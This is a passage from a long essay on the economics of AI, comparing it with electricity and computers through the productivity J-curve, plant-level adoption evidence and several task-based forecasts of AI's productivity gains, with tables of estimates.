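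Statistical evidence suggests that MacroMed was not unusual. Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2003), in *Computing Productivity*, studied 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. Measured over one year, firms that invested in computers gained about as much as a normal return would imply. Over five to seven years, the gain was up to five times as large. They attribute the difference to slow, expensive organisational changes that firms make alongside their computer purchases. Errors in the data may explain some of the difference, since they blur short-run changes more than long-run ones, but they probably don't explain all of it.

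This comparison over time is more informative than the high returns that earlier research reported. *Is Information Systems Spending Productive?* used data on 367 firms to estimate a gross return on computers of more than 50 percent a year. But in 1997 a personal computer had to earn a gross return of about 68 percent a year just to match other investments.

Finally, firms may have gained at one another's expense. A firm that uses computers to win customers from a rival, or to bargain down its suppliers' prices, becomes more profitable without adding to the economy's output. Brynjolfsson and Hitt accept that this happened to some extent. They cite estimates that buying online cut firms' input costs by 10 to 40 percent, and say that some of the saving was a transfer from suppliers to buyers. The rest came from efficiencies such as smaller inventories.

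If computers only helped firms take business from competitors in the same industry, the gains would cancel out in industry totals. Crafts reports that an industry study covering 1974 to 1991 found no effect of computer investment on total factor productivity. That result is consistent with such transfers, but also with firms being slow to reorganise around computers. The late-1990s productivity surge in industries that used computers heavily supports the second explanation. Transfers probably explain some of the difference between firms' returns and national statistics, but not why national productivity later took off.

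The shortage of computers and the slow pace of reorganisation seem to explain most of the delay in productivity gains. The two explanations are consistent with each other, because firms that had only just bought computers could hardly have finished reorganising around them.

### How the productivity J-curve works

Reorganisation also distorts productivity statistics. Statisticians record a computer as an investment, but if employees spend a year redesigning how the firm takes orders, statisticians record their wages as an ordinary cost, even though the new process may be useful for a decade. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson show that measured productivity is therefore too low while firms are making these complementary investments and too high once the investments raise output, a pattern they call the productivity J-curve.

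Suppose a firm has 100 workers, each of whom produces one unit of output a year, leaving aside its buildings and machines. For three years it takes 5 workers off production to redesign its processes around a new technology, so it invests 15 units of output in the redesign. All 100 workers then return to production, and the firm produces 3 extra units a year for six years, until the new processes become obsolete. It gets back 18 units for the 15 it invested, a return of about 4 percent a year.

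| Phase | Counted output | Uncounted investment | Workers | Input from uncounted capital | Measured productivity | True productivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100/100 = 1.00 | 100/100 = 1.00 |
| Years 1–3 | 95 | 5 | 100 | 0 | 95/100 = 0.95 | 100/100 = 1.00 |
| Years 4–9 | 103 | 0 | 100 | 3 | 103/100 = 1.03 | 103/103 = 1.00 |
| From year 10 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100/100 = 1.00 | 100/100 = 1.00 |

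Productivity here means total factor productivity. In the first three years, the same workforce appears to produce 5 percent less because the statistics don't count the redesign as output. In year 4, measured productivity jumps by more than 8 percent, from 0.95 to 1.03. True productivity never changes, because the firm has made an investment and earned an ordinary return on it. Output per worker really is higher in years 4 to 9, but the increase comes from capital deepening, and statisticians don't measure the added capital.

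For a whole economy, it is easier to work with growth rates. Let Y be counted output, U uncounted investment, K capital and L labour, and write g(Y) for the growth rate of Y, and so on. Wages are a share s of counted output. The full growth accounting equation has to include U as part of what the economy produces:

g(Y) + (U/Y) × g(U) = (1 − s + U/Y) × g(K) + s × g(L) + true productivity growth

The extra U/Y in capital's weight is there because the owners of capital receive the uncounted investment too. Statisticians leave out both terms that contain U, so they calculate:

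measured productivity growth = g(Y) − (1 − s) × g(K) − s × g(L)

Substituting the first equation into the second gives the error:

measured growth = true growth − (U/Y) × (g(U) − g(K))

Suppose uncounted investment is 4 percent of output and grows by 15 percent a year, while capital grows by 5 percent and statisticians measure that rate correctly. Measured growth is then 0.04 × (15 − 5) = 0.4 percentage points too low. If growth in uncounted investment later falls to 2 percent, measured growth is 0.04 × (5 − 2) = 0.12 points too high. When both grow at the same rate, the error disappears, however large the uncounted investment is. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that research and development comes with a great deal of uncounted investment, but this investment has grown so steadily that the correction is negligible.

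### How large the correction is

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate uncounted investment from share prices. They treat any market value above a firm's recorded assets as a sign of capital missing from the books. They had no suitable firm-level data for computers and software, so in their 2018 draft they assumed that each dollar of either goes with about ten dollars of market value. They based this on an earlier estimate of nearly twelve dollars, with a standard error of four. The size of the correction therefore depends on a rough multiplier and on investors having priced technology companies sensibly.

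Brynjolfsson and colleagues' final estimates, published in 2021, put the corrected level of American total factor productivity 15.9 percent above the official level at the end of 2017. Software accounted for more of the gap than hardware. A revised summary of the working paper puts the gap at 11.3 percent at the end of 2004.

These two figures imply that the correction adds about 0.3 points a year to growth between 2004 and 2017. Growth before 2004 also needed an upward correction, so the correction explains less than a quarter of the official 1.2-point slowdown, if any. In the 2018 draft, which used somewhat larger corrections, the correction raised growth before 2004 by more than growth afterwards, so the slowdown grew from 1.2 to 1.7 points.

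The J-curve does not explain the original paradox much better. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present Solow's observation as an example of it, but in their estimates the gap between measured and corrected productivity becomes noticeable only in the 1990s, after Solow had made his remark. The logic of the J-curve is sound, and trillions of dollars of investment may well have gone uncounted, but these estimates do not show that the J-curve caused either slow period.

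### Evidence from factories that adopted AI

Researchers can also look for a J-curve in individual plants. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, by McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026), describes a Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 American manufacturing plants. In 2021, 22.8 percent of them used AI. These systems predated ChatGPT and did jobs such as inspecting products or predicting when machines would need maintenance.

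In a companion paper, *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) compare these plants' performance. Plants that scored one standard deviation higher on an index of AI use had 1.3 percent lower total factor productivity than otherwise similar plants. A separate analysis, which followed firms from 2012 to 2017, found a loss of about 2 percent.

Well-run plants may be more likely to adopt AI, which would hide some of the productivity loss it causes. To address this, McElheran and colleagues used plant managers' answers about whether a lack of AI expertise was holding them back. They argue that this expertise affects a plant's productivity only through the plant's use of AI. The method gives a loss of 44 percent for plants whose decision to adopt AI depended on having the expertise, which were about 3 percent of the sample. The result suggests that the initial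 effect was negative, but it isn't an estimate for a typical factory.

The later rise is less well established. Sales, employment and labour productivity grew faster over the next four years at firms that were using AI by 2017, but the data cover only firms that survived. They also do not show when, or whether, the gains made up for the losses.

McElheran and colleagues attribute most of the early losses in this J-curve to real disruption, whereas in the worked example the firm lost nothing and the statistics were wrong. Plants that adopted AI accumulated more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut jobs. Michael Kiley, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had made a similar argument about computers in 1999. He subtracted the cost of disruption from computers' contribution to growth and concluded that they had lowered it by about 0.3 percentage points a year since the mid-1970s.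 Oliner and Sichel thought this went too far. Kiley's model implied that the costs of training and support would fall sharply once the investment boom was over, but old computer systems need constant attention too.

When a plant loses output while its staff learn a new system, some of that loss is an investment, because they will use the knowledge later. But this does not explain all the losses McElheran and colleagues found. Losses were worst in plants at least 25 years old, where about half of the loss came from abandoning management practices that had worked, such as reviewing performance figures with shop-floor employees. Staff at younger plants had less to unlearn, as MacroMed's managers discovered when they started again on a new site.

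## The view that AI will follow the earlier pattern

The view that AI will repeat the record of earlier general-purpose technologies combines two independent claims. The first is that the gains will come slowly, because organisations are slow to change. The second is that the gains will be modest, because AI will make only part of the economy's work cheaper. Computer scientists have made the best-known case for slow gains, while economists have made the case for modest ones, though some of these economists think the gains could start within a few years.

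### Why the gains should take decades

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain why they expect AI's transformative economic effects to take decades. This is their median outcome, and they do not attach probabilities to it. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that its effects depend heavily on what organisations and governments do with it. The word does not mean minor, since they also apply it to electricity and the internet.

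Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four processes that people often mix up when they talk about AI progress. Researchers invent methods, such as large language models. Companies turn the methods into products, such as a code editor with a model built in. People and firms decide to use the products. Finally, organisations, laws and professional norms adapt to them.

Each process has its own speed limit. In his slides on the essay, Narayanan stresses the big gap between models and products, and warns that tests of a model do not show whether a product built on it will be useful. For example, to sell a model that can read X-rays as well as a radiologist, a company has to make it reliable on blurred images and unusual patients, and connect it to each hospital's records. Radiologists have to learn when to overrule it. The hospital has to reassign the radiologists' work, and someone has to settle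 who is liable when the model misses a tumour.

Better research methods directly speed up only the first of these processes. Suppose the four took 2, 3, 5 and 15 years, one after the other. Making research ten times faster would shorten the total from 25 years to a little over 23. In practice the stages overlap. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, describes progress in this view as a messy feedback between research and real-world use, so slow adoption can also hold back research.

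Of the three usual precedents, only electricity and computers support the claim that adaptation is the slowest stage. Electric motors fit this claim closely, since engineers understood the best factory layout long before most factories adopted it. Steam fits less well because its main obstacle was cost.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone can predict a technology's effects from its capabilities. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which they wrote later in 2025, notes that the spread of AI companions surprised most observers, while the election manipulation many had predicted did not happen. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts of sudden transformation, and also a reason to treat the timetable of decades as uncertain.

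The view has since changed. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. They still think that human and organisational change will set the pace. The 2025 essay described speed limits at every stage, including the invention of methods. The newer version relies mostly on limits at the later stages, so a rapid reorganisation of large firms would be evidence against it, but further leaps in model capabilities would not.

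Medicine is their main example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. Trials then become the bottleneck, a task or input that stays scarce and so limits total output when everything else becomes cheap. Unlike many sceptics, Kapoor and colleagues also ask whether trials could be faster, for example if drugs were tested in computer simulations. If governments and firms can ease such bottlenecks, the 40 years that electricity took are no guide to how long AI must take.

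They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose answers are easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first trials of AI agents on open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents produced. Redesigning a hospital or an insurance company is also open-ended, and nobody can score the result automatically. If the gap persists, AI will help least with this kind of redesign, which is the stage that takes longest.

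*AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but says it doesn't follow that AI is continuous with past technologies. The objection is sound, because a slow first decade is compatible with both views. Firms that start from scratch could also avoid much of the adaptation, as MacroMed did when it moved its machines to a new site. But new firms need time to grow and take customers from old ones, and factory electrification in the 1920s also had to wait for new construction. The case for delay seems strong against a transformation within two or three years, but it is much weaker as support for any particular number of decades. Whether firms are taking up AI faster than they took up computers has to be judged from the adoption data.

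### Reading the size of the gain from history

The simplest way to forecast the size of AI's economic effect is to assume it will match that of an earlier technological wave. *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) compares labour productivity growth before, during and after two such waves.

| Wave | Before | During | After | Rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity in Europe | 1.8% (1899–1913) | 3.1% (1921–32) | 1.4% (1933–38) | 1.3 points |
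| Information technology in the United States | 1.4% (1984–95) | 2.2% (1996–2007) | 1.0% (2008–17) | 0.8 points |

They conclude that AI should add between 0.8 and 1.3 percentage points a year over the next decade. They estimate that electricity's gains took about thirty years to arrive, and they count AI's delay from the 1990s, when machine learning began to displace hand-written rules. AI's gains should therefore arrive in the next few years, though this date depends on the chosen starting point, as do the lags for steam and electricity.

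The method assigns the whole change in growth between one period and the next to a single technology. Oliner and Sichel attributed only about two-thirds of the American speed-up of the late 1990s to information technology, which would reduce the American figure from 0.8 points to about 0.5. The European figure is harder to correct. Aghion and Bunel leave out 1914 to 1920 to exclude the First World War and the recovery from it, but rebuilding in France and Belgium continued well into the 1920s. Crafts's estimate for electricity in the United States, which tries to isolate the technology's contribution, was 0.54 points a year.

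Both figures also depend on the choice of years, because they measure growth during a surge. In both cases, growth then fell below its earlier rate. Averaged over the surge and the years after it, growth exceeded the earlier rate by about 0.7 points for electricity and 0.25 for information technology. These averages probably understate the technologies' effect, because the later years include the Depression and the 2008 financial crisis. Aghion and Bunel expect this part of AI's effect to end once the whole economy has adopted the technology.

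### Building the size up from tasks

The other method ignores the historical waves and starts from the work that AI can do. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, the published version of his 2024 paper, relies on a result called Hulten's theorem. Suppose firms spend 2 percent of GDP on bookkeeping, and AI cuts its cost by a quarter. The economy can then do the same bookkeeping with resources worth 0.5 percent of GDP less, and use them for something else. Adding up such savings over all tasks gives:

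gain in total factor productivity = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

The share is a share of GDP, so expensive tasks count for more. Each of the two terms has two parts:

share of tasks affected = share AI could help with × share of those where using it pays

average cost saving = saving in labour costs × labour's share of the cost

The last part is there because AI in this calculation saves only labour, and firms also pay for buildings and machines. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, a web page with a calculator for trying out different assumptions, lists Acemoglu's inputs. They give:

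0.20 × 0.23 = 0.046, or 4.6 percent of tasks

0.27 × 0.535 = 0.144, or a saving of about 14 percent

0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66 percent over ten years

That is about 0.07 percentage points a year. Since the result is a product, doubling any one input doubles it.

Aghion and Bunel trace where the inputs came from. The 20 percent is the estimated share of tasks that language models could speed up substantially. The 23 percent comes from a study of computer vision that estimated how often American firms would save money by automating a visual task at the prices of the time. The 27 percent is the average from two experiments, in which AI raised the productivity of customer service staff by 14 percent and of analysts by 40 percent. Acemoglu left out a third experiment, in which programmers' productivity rose by 56 percent, because its task was too narrow.

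Aghion and Bunel put different numbers into the same formula. They use research that looked at the abilities each job requires, which puts the exposed share at 60 percent. They raise the profitable share to 50 percent, because computing costs had been falling by about 22 percent a year and the computer vision study had projected what such a fall would do over a decade. They include the programmers, and count the customer service gain at the roughly 25 percent it reached after a few months, which brings the average saving to 40 percent. With a labour share of 0.57, the result is:

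0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068, or 6.8 percent over ten years

This is 0.68 points a year, ten times Acemoglu's figure. The lowest plausible values for every input give 0.07 points, and the highest give 1.24.

### Anthropic's estimate and what drives the gaps

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reached a larger estimate from records of actual use in *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025). It had Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimate how long each task took with AI and how long it would have taken a professional without it. The average time saving was about 80 percent. Anthropic weighted each task by the wages paid for it, assumed no saving on tasks that did not appear in the conversations, and assumed that the whole economy would adopt the models of late 2025 within ten years. Labour productivity would then grow 1.8 percentage points a year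 faster, and total factor productivity about 1.1 points faster.

A worker who finishes a task in a fifth of the time is five times as productive at it. Anthropic measures that gain by the natural logarithm of 5, which is 1.61. A rise of 1.8 percentage points a year adds up to 18 percent over a decade. If every affected task had the average saving, the affected tasks would make up 0.18 ÷ 1.61 = 0.11, or about 11 percent of paid work.

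| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of tasks affected | 4.6% | 30% | about 11% |
| Saving in labour costs per task | 0.27 | 0.40 | 1.61 (80% of the time) |
| Labour share | 0.535 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10.8% |
| Percentage points a year | 0.07 | 0.68 | 1.08 |

Aghion and Bunel differ from Acemoglu mainly over how much of the economy AI will reach. Their share of affected tasks is 6.5 times his, and their saving per task is 1.5 times his. Anthropic's estimate differs from Acemoglu's mainly in the saving per task, which is 6 times his, while its share of affected tasks is 2.4 times his. If the tasks in Anthropic's data brought only Aghion and Bunel's saving of 40 percent, they would add less than 0.3 percentage points a year.

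The logarithm accounts for some of this. It is the right measure if people respond to cheaper work by having five times as much of it done, as a company may well do with software but probably not with tax returns. If they want only as much as before, the saving can't exceed 80 percent of what the work used to cost, and the ten-year gain falls from 10.8 to about 5.4 percent.

There are also reasons to doubt the 80 percent figure. Claude had no data on the time people spent checking or correcting its work after a conversation ended. Anthropic notes that controlled trials had usually found smaller savings, ranging from 56 percent to below zero. It also tested Claude's time estimates on 1,000 software tasks with recorded times. Claude's estimates were nearly as good as the developers' own, but neither were very accurate. The correlation with the actual times was 0.44 for Claude and 0.50 for the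 developers.

Anthropic later cut its forecast of 1.8 points, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*. Accounting for tasks at which Claude fails lowered it to between 1.0 and 1.2 points, and also accounting for essential tasks that AI cannot speed up lowered it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Anthropic converts labour productivity into total factor productivity by multiplying by the labour share of 0.6, which here gives roughly 0.4 to 0.5 points. That is less than Aghion and Bunel's central estimate but at least five times Acemoglu's.

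### Which inputs are out of date

Acemoglu's 23 percent is out of date. It rests on the assumption that the cost of using AI would stay the same for ten years, and it came from image recognition, while most of the AI that firms have adopted since works with text and code. The resulting estimate of 4.6 percent of tasks looks too low. By late 2025, the tasks for which people were already using Claude accounted for about 11 percent of paid work on the calculation above. That figure shows where people found AI worth trying, but it doesn't measure actual use, because they did not use Claude every time one of those tasks came up.

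The experiments behind the 27 percent figure tested early language models, mostly on short tasks. Models can now do much longer ones. Anthropic estimates, according to The Decoder, that people working with Claude in conversation succeed at least half the time on tasks of up to about 19 hours.

Acemoglu's numbers are a lower bound in newer forecasts. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, models three scenarios without assigning them probabilities. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that in the modest scenario, AI does 4 percent of the economy's tasks by 2030, close to the share Acemoglu expected by 2034. GDP is then 1.6 percent higher than it would have been without AI. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* compares this to the effect of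 the internet. In the substantial scenario, AI does 12 percent of tasks and GDP is 8.3 percent higher. In the extreme one, it does nearly a third and GDP is 32 percent higher.

The first-order version of their model is Acemoglu's formula again. The MIT Stone Center sets out the inputs, which for the substantial scenario are:

0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 × 0.60 = 0.032, or 3.2 percent over six years

The formula gives 0.7 percent in the modest scenario and 14.4 percent in the extreme one. GDP rises by more than these figures because firms also invest in more capital. The size of the effect therefore depends on the assumptions used in the formula, which gives a historically unprecedented result if AI reaches half of all tasks and firms use it for most of them.

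Better models have done less to settle how much time people save after checking and correcting the output. They also don't answer the objection that the formula covers too little. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that it omits the most important channels, especially research, where wider use of computing could double productivity growth. Acemoglu says the calculation holds as long as AI works through cost savings and productivity gains on individual tasks. It would fail for a technology that mainly created new products. For example, an 1890 forecast of the electric motor's effect based on the coal it saved would have been wrong.

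He replies that nobody has yet identified the new uses. "Where will the new tasks for humans with generative AI come from?" he asks in MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*. That is a fair challenge to anyone who adds a large number for unknown benefits. But the factory owners Devine describes could not have named most of the later gains from electric motors either, so failing to name AI's gains now is weak evidence that they won't come. The 0.66 percent figure is best read as an estimate of one part of AI's effect, based on 2024 inputs.

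### Checking the output

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, thinks AI will add less to productivity growth than computers, the last general-purpose technology, because people have to check its output, a bottleneck that earlier digital tools largely avoided. Computers made it faster to calculate and find information. A spreadsheet could pass on a wrong number that someone had typed in, but its arithmetic was reliable, and an article found online was the same as the one in the library. AI writes the article itself, and its mistakes can look plausible, so the person checking it needs the expertise that AI was supposed to replace.

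Frey calls this the verification tax. In April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had to answer for a bankruptcy filing that contained citations invented by AI. The firm's own reviewers had missed them, but the opposing lawyers caught them. Frey expects the tax to be highest in fields such as law, medicine and engineering, where someone is accountable for the outcome and errors are hard to spot. He also worries that firms will hire fewer junior staff, and so train fewer people who could do the checking later.

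In the task formula, his argument implies a lower saving per task. If AI saves 80 percent of the time, as in Anthropic's data, a job that used to take an hour takes 12 minutes. If checking takes another 32 minutes, the saving falls to 27 percent, which is Acemoglu's figure. If checking takes more than 48 minutes, the job takes longer with AI than without it.

Frey cites evidence that an AI assistant raised productivity by 14 percent in customer support, where answers are standard and easy to judge, while experienced programmers working on their own projects took 19 percent longer with AI. However, the programmers used tools from early 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. The trial shows that checking AI output can cancel the whole productivity gain, but it is poor evidence that this still happens in programming.

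The best reply is that checking takes less work as models make fewer errors, because a supervisor can then inspect a sample instead of every item. Programmers can also run automated tests, and checking a legal citation takes much less time than finding a relevant case. Frey's own remedies include audit trails, records of where claims come from and clear standards of diligence. These are complementary investments like those that electricity and computers needed. Once firms and courts have made them, checking should take much less work, so his argument supports a delayed effect more than a permanently small one. His bottleneck could still last in work where only an expert's judgement can tell good output from bad.

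### Whether people want what AI makes cheap

The economist Diane Coyle raises a different objection in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'*, published by Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy in December 2026. She argues that most studies of AI examine how much more the economy could produce, but few examine what the extra output would be for. In her view, growth comes from meeting human needs, so a problem stops driving growth once a technology has solved it cheaply.

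Coyle imagines a monk in 1450 who sees a printing press. Copying an illuminated manuscript took about two years, and all of Europe produced perhaps 50,000 a year. Within fifty years, presses were producing millions of books a year. Printing now accounts for 0.5 percent of British GDP, though the monk might have expected it to become the main source of economic growth. Generating electricity accounts for about 2 percent. Between the mid-nineteenth and late twentieth centuries, the working time needed to pay for an hour of good reading light fell from three hours to under half a second. Coyle expects AI's share of the economy to shrink in the same way, as spending moves to things that stay scarce, such as trust and human relationships.

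Under the task formula, each improvement in AI adds less to growth than the last unless AI moves on to new kinds of work or people find new uses for the old kind. Suppose a kind of work takes up 10 percent of all spending, and AI cuts its cost by 90 percent. If people buy the same amount as before, they save 9 percent of total spending. The work now takes up only about 1 percent of what remains, so a second 90 percent cut saves about 1 percent.

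But a technology with a small share today may still have contributed a lot to growth while it was spreading. Light takes up so little of our spending because it became more than 20,000 times cheaper. Electricity added about half a percentage point a year to American growth as it spread. Coyle's argument is a good reason to expect AI's effect to fade eventually, but it puts no clear limit on growth during the next ten or twenty years.

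This view also leaves room for AI to find new things that people want. Coyle grants that AI's potential for discovery is immense. Aghion and Bunel think that AI could permanently raise the growth rate by helping to produce ideas, and cite the glass polishers whose lenses revealed microorganisms. Their estimates cover only the production of existing goods and services, not this effect. They also warn that although a model can propose millions of new materials, someone must still test each one in a laboratory, and Coyle would add that people must also want them.

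### The forecasts compared

Aghion and Bunel's historical figures of 0.8 and 1.3 points are for labour productivity. Anthropic's conversion puts them at about 0.5 and 0.8 points of total factor productivity. Aghion and Bunel's task formula gives 0.68, so their two methods agree better than they appear to. This agreement is only moderately reassuring because the formula allows such a wide range.

The table lists the main forecasts, with the MIT Stone Center's yearly rates for the three scenarios. It leaves out a 2023 forecast by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek. Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) lists that forecast at 2.8 points a year, but Korinek and colleagues now group it with forecasts of about 1.5.

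| Forecast | Method | Horizon | Added percentage points a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Total factor productivity** | | | |
| Acemoglu | Task formula | Ten years | 0.07 |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | Task model | Six years, to 2030 | 0.12 |
| Arnon | Task formula with an adoption curve | Peak year, 2032 | 0.2 |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | Task model | Six years, to 2030 | 0.51 |
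| Aghion and Bunel | Task formula | Ten years | 0.68 (range 0.07 to 1.24) |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | Task model | Six years, to 2030 | 2.10 |
| **Labour productivity** | | | |
| OECD | Task savings scaled up to the economy | Ten years | 0.4 to 1.3 |
| Anthropic, corrected for failures and bottlenecks | Time saved in conversations | Ten years | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Aghion and Bunel | Computer wave in the United States | Ten years | 0.8 |
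| Aghion and Bunel | Electricity wave in Europe | Ten years | 1.3 |
| Goldman Sachs | Share of work AI could replace or assist | Ten years after wide adoption | Just under 1.5 |
| Anthropic, first estimate | Time saved in conversations | Ten years | 1.8 |

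## The view that AI fits the class but will pay off sooner or for longer

Most of the modest forecasts cover ten years or less and count only savings on work that people already do. Some economists accept that AI is a general-purpose technology but think these forecasts leave out part of the gains. They expect the gains to come sooner, last longer, or both.

### Light bulb, dynamo and microscope

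In a 2025 working paper, Baily and three other economists at the Brookings Institution and the Federal Reserve sorted inventions into three kinds, each named after an example.

- **Light bulb.** Better light made workplaces safer and more productive. Growth was higher while employers were installing bulbs, and the extra growth ended once they all had them.
- **Dynamo.** This is the general-purpose technology, in which one round of gains follows another.
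- **Microscope.** This is the invention of a method of invention, a technology that makes research itself more productive. Another example is the hybridisation of corn, which gave breeders a way to keep creating new varieties.

If a light bulb makes the economy 5 percent more productive over ten years, it adds 0.5 percentage points a year to growth for that decade and nothing afterwards. A dynamo that sets off three such rounds in succession adds 0.5 points a year for thirty years. If research normally contributes 1 point a year, a microscope that makes researchers 20 percent more productive adds only 0.2 points a year, but it keeps doing so. Ignoring compounding, the microscope's total gain passes the light bulb's after 25 years and the dynamo's after 75. A ten-year forecast would capture little of that gain. The example assumes that discoveries don't get harder to make, which may be wrong.

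The paper's lists of general-purpose technologies and inventions of a method of invention both include printing, computers and the internet. The productivity surge from computers lasted about ten years, which weakens the case for expecting AI to raise growth for a long time because it belongs to both categories.

### Where generative AI belongs

The published version, *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026), keeps the distinction but drops the names "light bulb" and "dynamo". It classifies generative AI, which produces text, code and images, as both a general-purpose technology and an invention of a method of invention.

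The case that AI is a general-purpose technology is fairly strong. Its use is spreading, and people have built other inventions on AI models. One was ChatGPT, a chat window that let people use a model without programming. Later ones include software that connects models to robots, and agents that can handle a patient's appointments and insurance claims.

The models also keep improving. Baily and colleagues focus on improvements that deliver more for the same cost, since better performance that comes only from a developer spending more is not a gain in productivity. Until 2024, the cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months. Graphics chips improved too. A $349 chip could do 0.3 trillion calculations a second in 2007, and a $299 chip could do 15.1 trillion in 2024, so the price of a given amount of computing fell by a factor of nearly 60.

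The evidence that AI is an invention of a method of invention is weaker. Baily and colleagues describe many possible uses in research, such as repairing flawed telescope images, analysing large collections of text, and testing drugs on computer replicas of patients. They also mention drafting grant applications and literature reviews, but say it is an open question whether this saves time once someone has checked the drafts.

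The statistics in the Baily and colleagues working paper show that researchers are interested in AI, but not that research has become more productive. American patents related to AI rose by about 50 percent but reached that level in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. Since 2023, around 60 listed companies a quarter have mentioned AI in connection with research when presenting results to investors. Scientists account for 6.4 percent of requests to Anthropic's Claude models and only 0.9 percent of American jobs, but the tasks most closely tied to scientific discovery make up 0.9 percent of requests.

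Early drafts of that paper cited a 2024 study that appeared to show AI greatly speeding up the discovery of new materials. Its author's university later questioned whether the work was genuine, and Baily and colleagues stopped relying on it. They noted that credible evidence on this point would be timely.

They also discuss whether AI can understand the laws behind what it observes. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to play the board game Othello without giving it the rules. It played appropriately even in a situation absent from its training data, which the researchers took as a sign that it had formed an internal model of the game. Others think it had only learned a collection of rules of thumb. The answer matters more for whether AI could replace scientists than for whether it can help them, since microscopes made biologists more productive without understanding cells.

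Baily and colleagues expect a "noteworthy" rise in labour productivity but give no figure, and they warn that integration may be slow. Engineers had the transistor and the basic design of computers by the end of the 1940s, but the productivity surge came about fifty years later. Earlier kinds of AI spread mostly among firms that were digital from the start and had little to reorganise. Companies may also build more data centres than they turn out to need.

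Their last warning is that AI could help the economy without raising its overall growth rate. Today's growth already includes gains from earlier digital technology, and those gains may be fading. If they fall by 0.3 points a year while generative AI adds 0.3, overall growth will not change.

### Crafts and the method of invention

The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead wrote in 1925 that the industrial revolution had invented the method of invention. Kishtainy (2025) takes this to mean that people found ways to turn scientific knowledge into useful products, in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine. Crafts (2021) argues in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology* that the invention of this method was the essence of the industrial revolution. Productivity grew slowly at the time, but technological progress was faster in the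 long run. Because AI may make research and development more productive, Crafts thinks it could be the basis of another such revolution.

If he is right, the growth increments for steam, electricity and computers may be the wrong guide to AI's long-run effect. Growth accounting attributes 0.02 percentage points of growth a year to steam in 1800–1830. It does not separately measure the contribution of the new method of invention, which presumably helped produce many later technologies, perhaps including the dynamo. A comparable improvement in research could be worth far more than any single technology in the class.

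But this is one case, with no clear starting date and no measured effect. The method was also a set of habits and institutions, so it is hard to compare with a product that a laboratory can buy. Scientific instruments give little reason to expect quick results. The telescope dates from 1608 and the compound microscope from about 1620, yet the economic historian Joel Mokyr (2020) describes growth before 1800 as very low. The history of invention therefore supports expecting AI to pay off for a long time but, if anything, to start late.

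### Whether the lags are getting shorter

Crafts has separate reasons for expecting AI to pay off sooner than steam or electricity did. In the University of Sussex's *AI’s emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers* (2021), he says Western societies have become better at exploiting new technology because of stronger science, more spending on research and more sophisticated capital markets. By his count, the main gains took about 80 years for steam and 40 for electricity. If computers took less than 40 years, AI might take even less time.

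Whether computers took less time than electricity to raise productivity depends on the starting date. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) starts counting when each technology reaches a 1 percent share in the median industry, measured in horsepower for electricity and in capital for information technology. For the end dates, a chapter by Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson on AI and the productivity paradox finds that American labour productivity began to accelerate in 1915 and again in 1995. The table combines these dates with the early milestones for each technology.

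| Clock starts when | Electricity | Computers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The basic technology exists | 34 years (1881 to 1915) | Nearly 50 years (late 1940s to 1995) |
| It has a 1 percent share in the median industry | 21 years (1894 to 1915) | 24 years (1971 to 1995) |

Computers were no faster than electricity on either count. Jovanovic and Rousseau also found that computers spread more slowly. Adoption of electricity stopped speeding up around 1905, 11 years after the starting date they use, while adoption of information technology kept speeding up until about 1997, 26 years after its starting date. The adoption shares for the two technologies measure different things, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't show adoption times steadily shortening.

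That leaves one drop, from steam to electricity, and even that depends on the year from which steam's lag is counted. Three lags in descending order would still be weak evidence of a trend, because three unrelated numbers fall in that order one time in six. It is also unclear how to extend the series. If each lag were half the one before, computers would have taken 20 years and AI would take 10, but computers took longer than 20 years. If AI instead repeats the roughly 25 slow years that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in both earlier eras, and the count starts with ChatGPT, the acceleration will begin around 2047.

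Crafts makes a better argument from the size of the early gains. Even before their surge, computers were adding more to yearly growth than steam ever had, in large part because computer prices were falling rapidly. If the cost of running AI keeps falling as quickly, AI could contribute noticeably to growth long before most firms have reorganised around it.

### What delivery over existing networks saves

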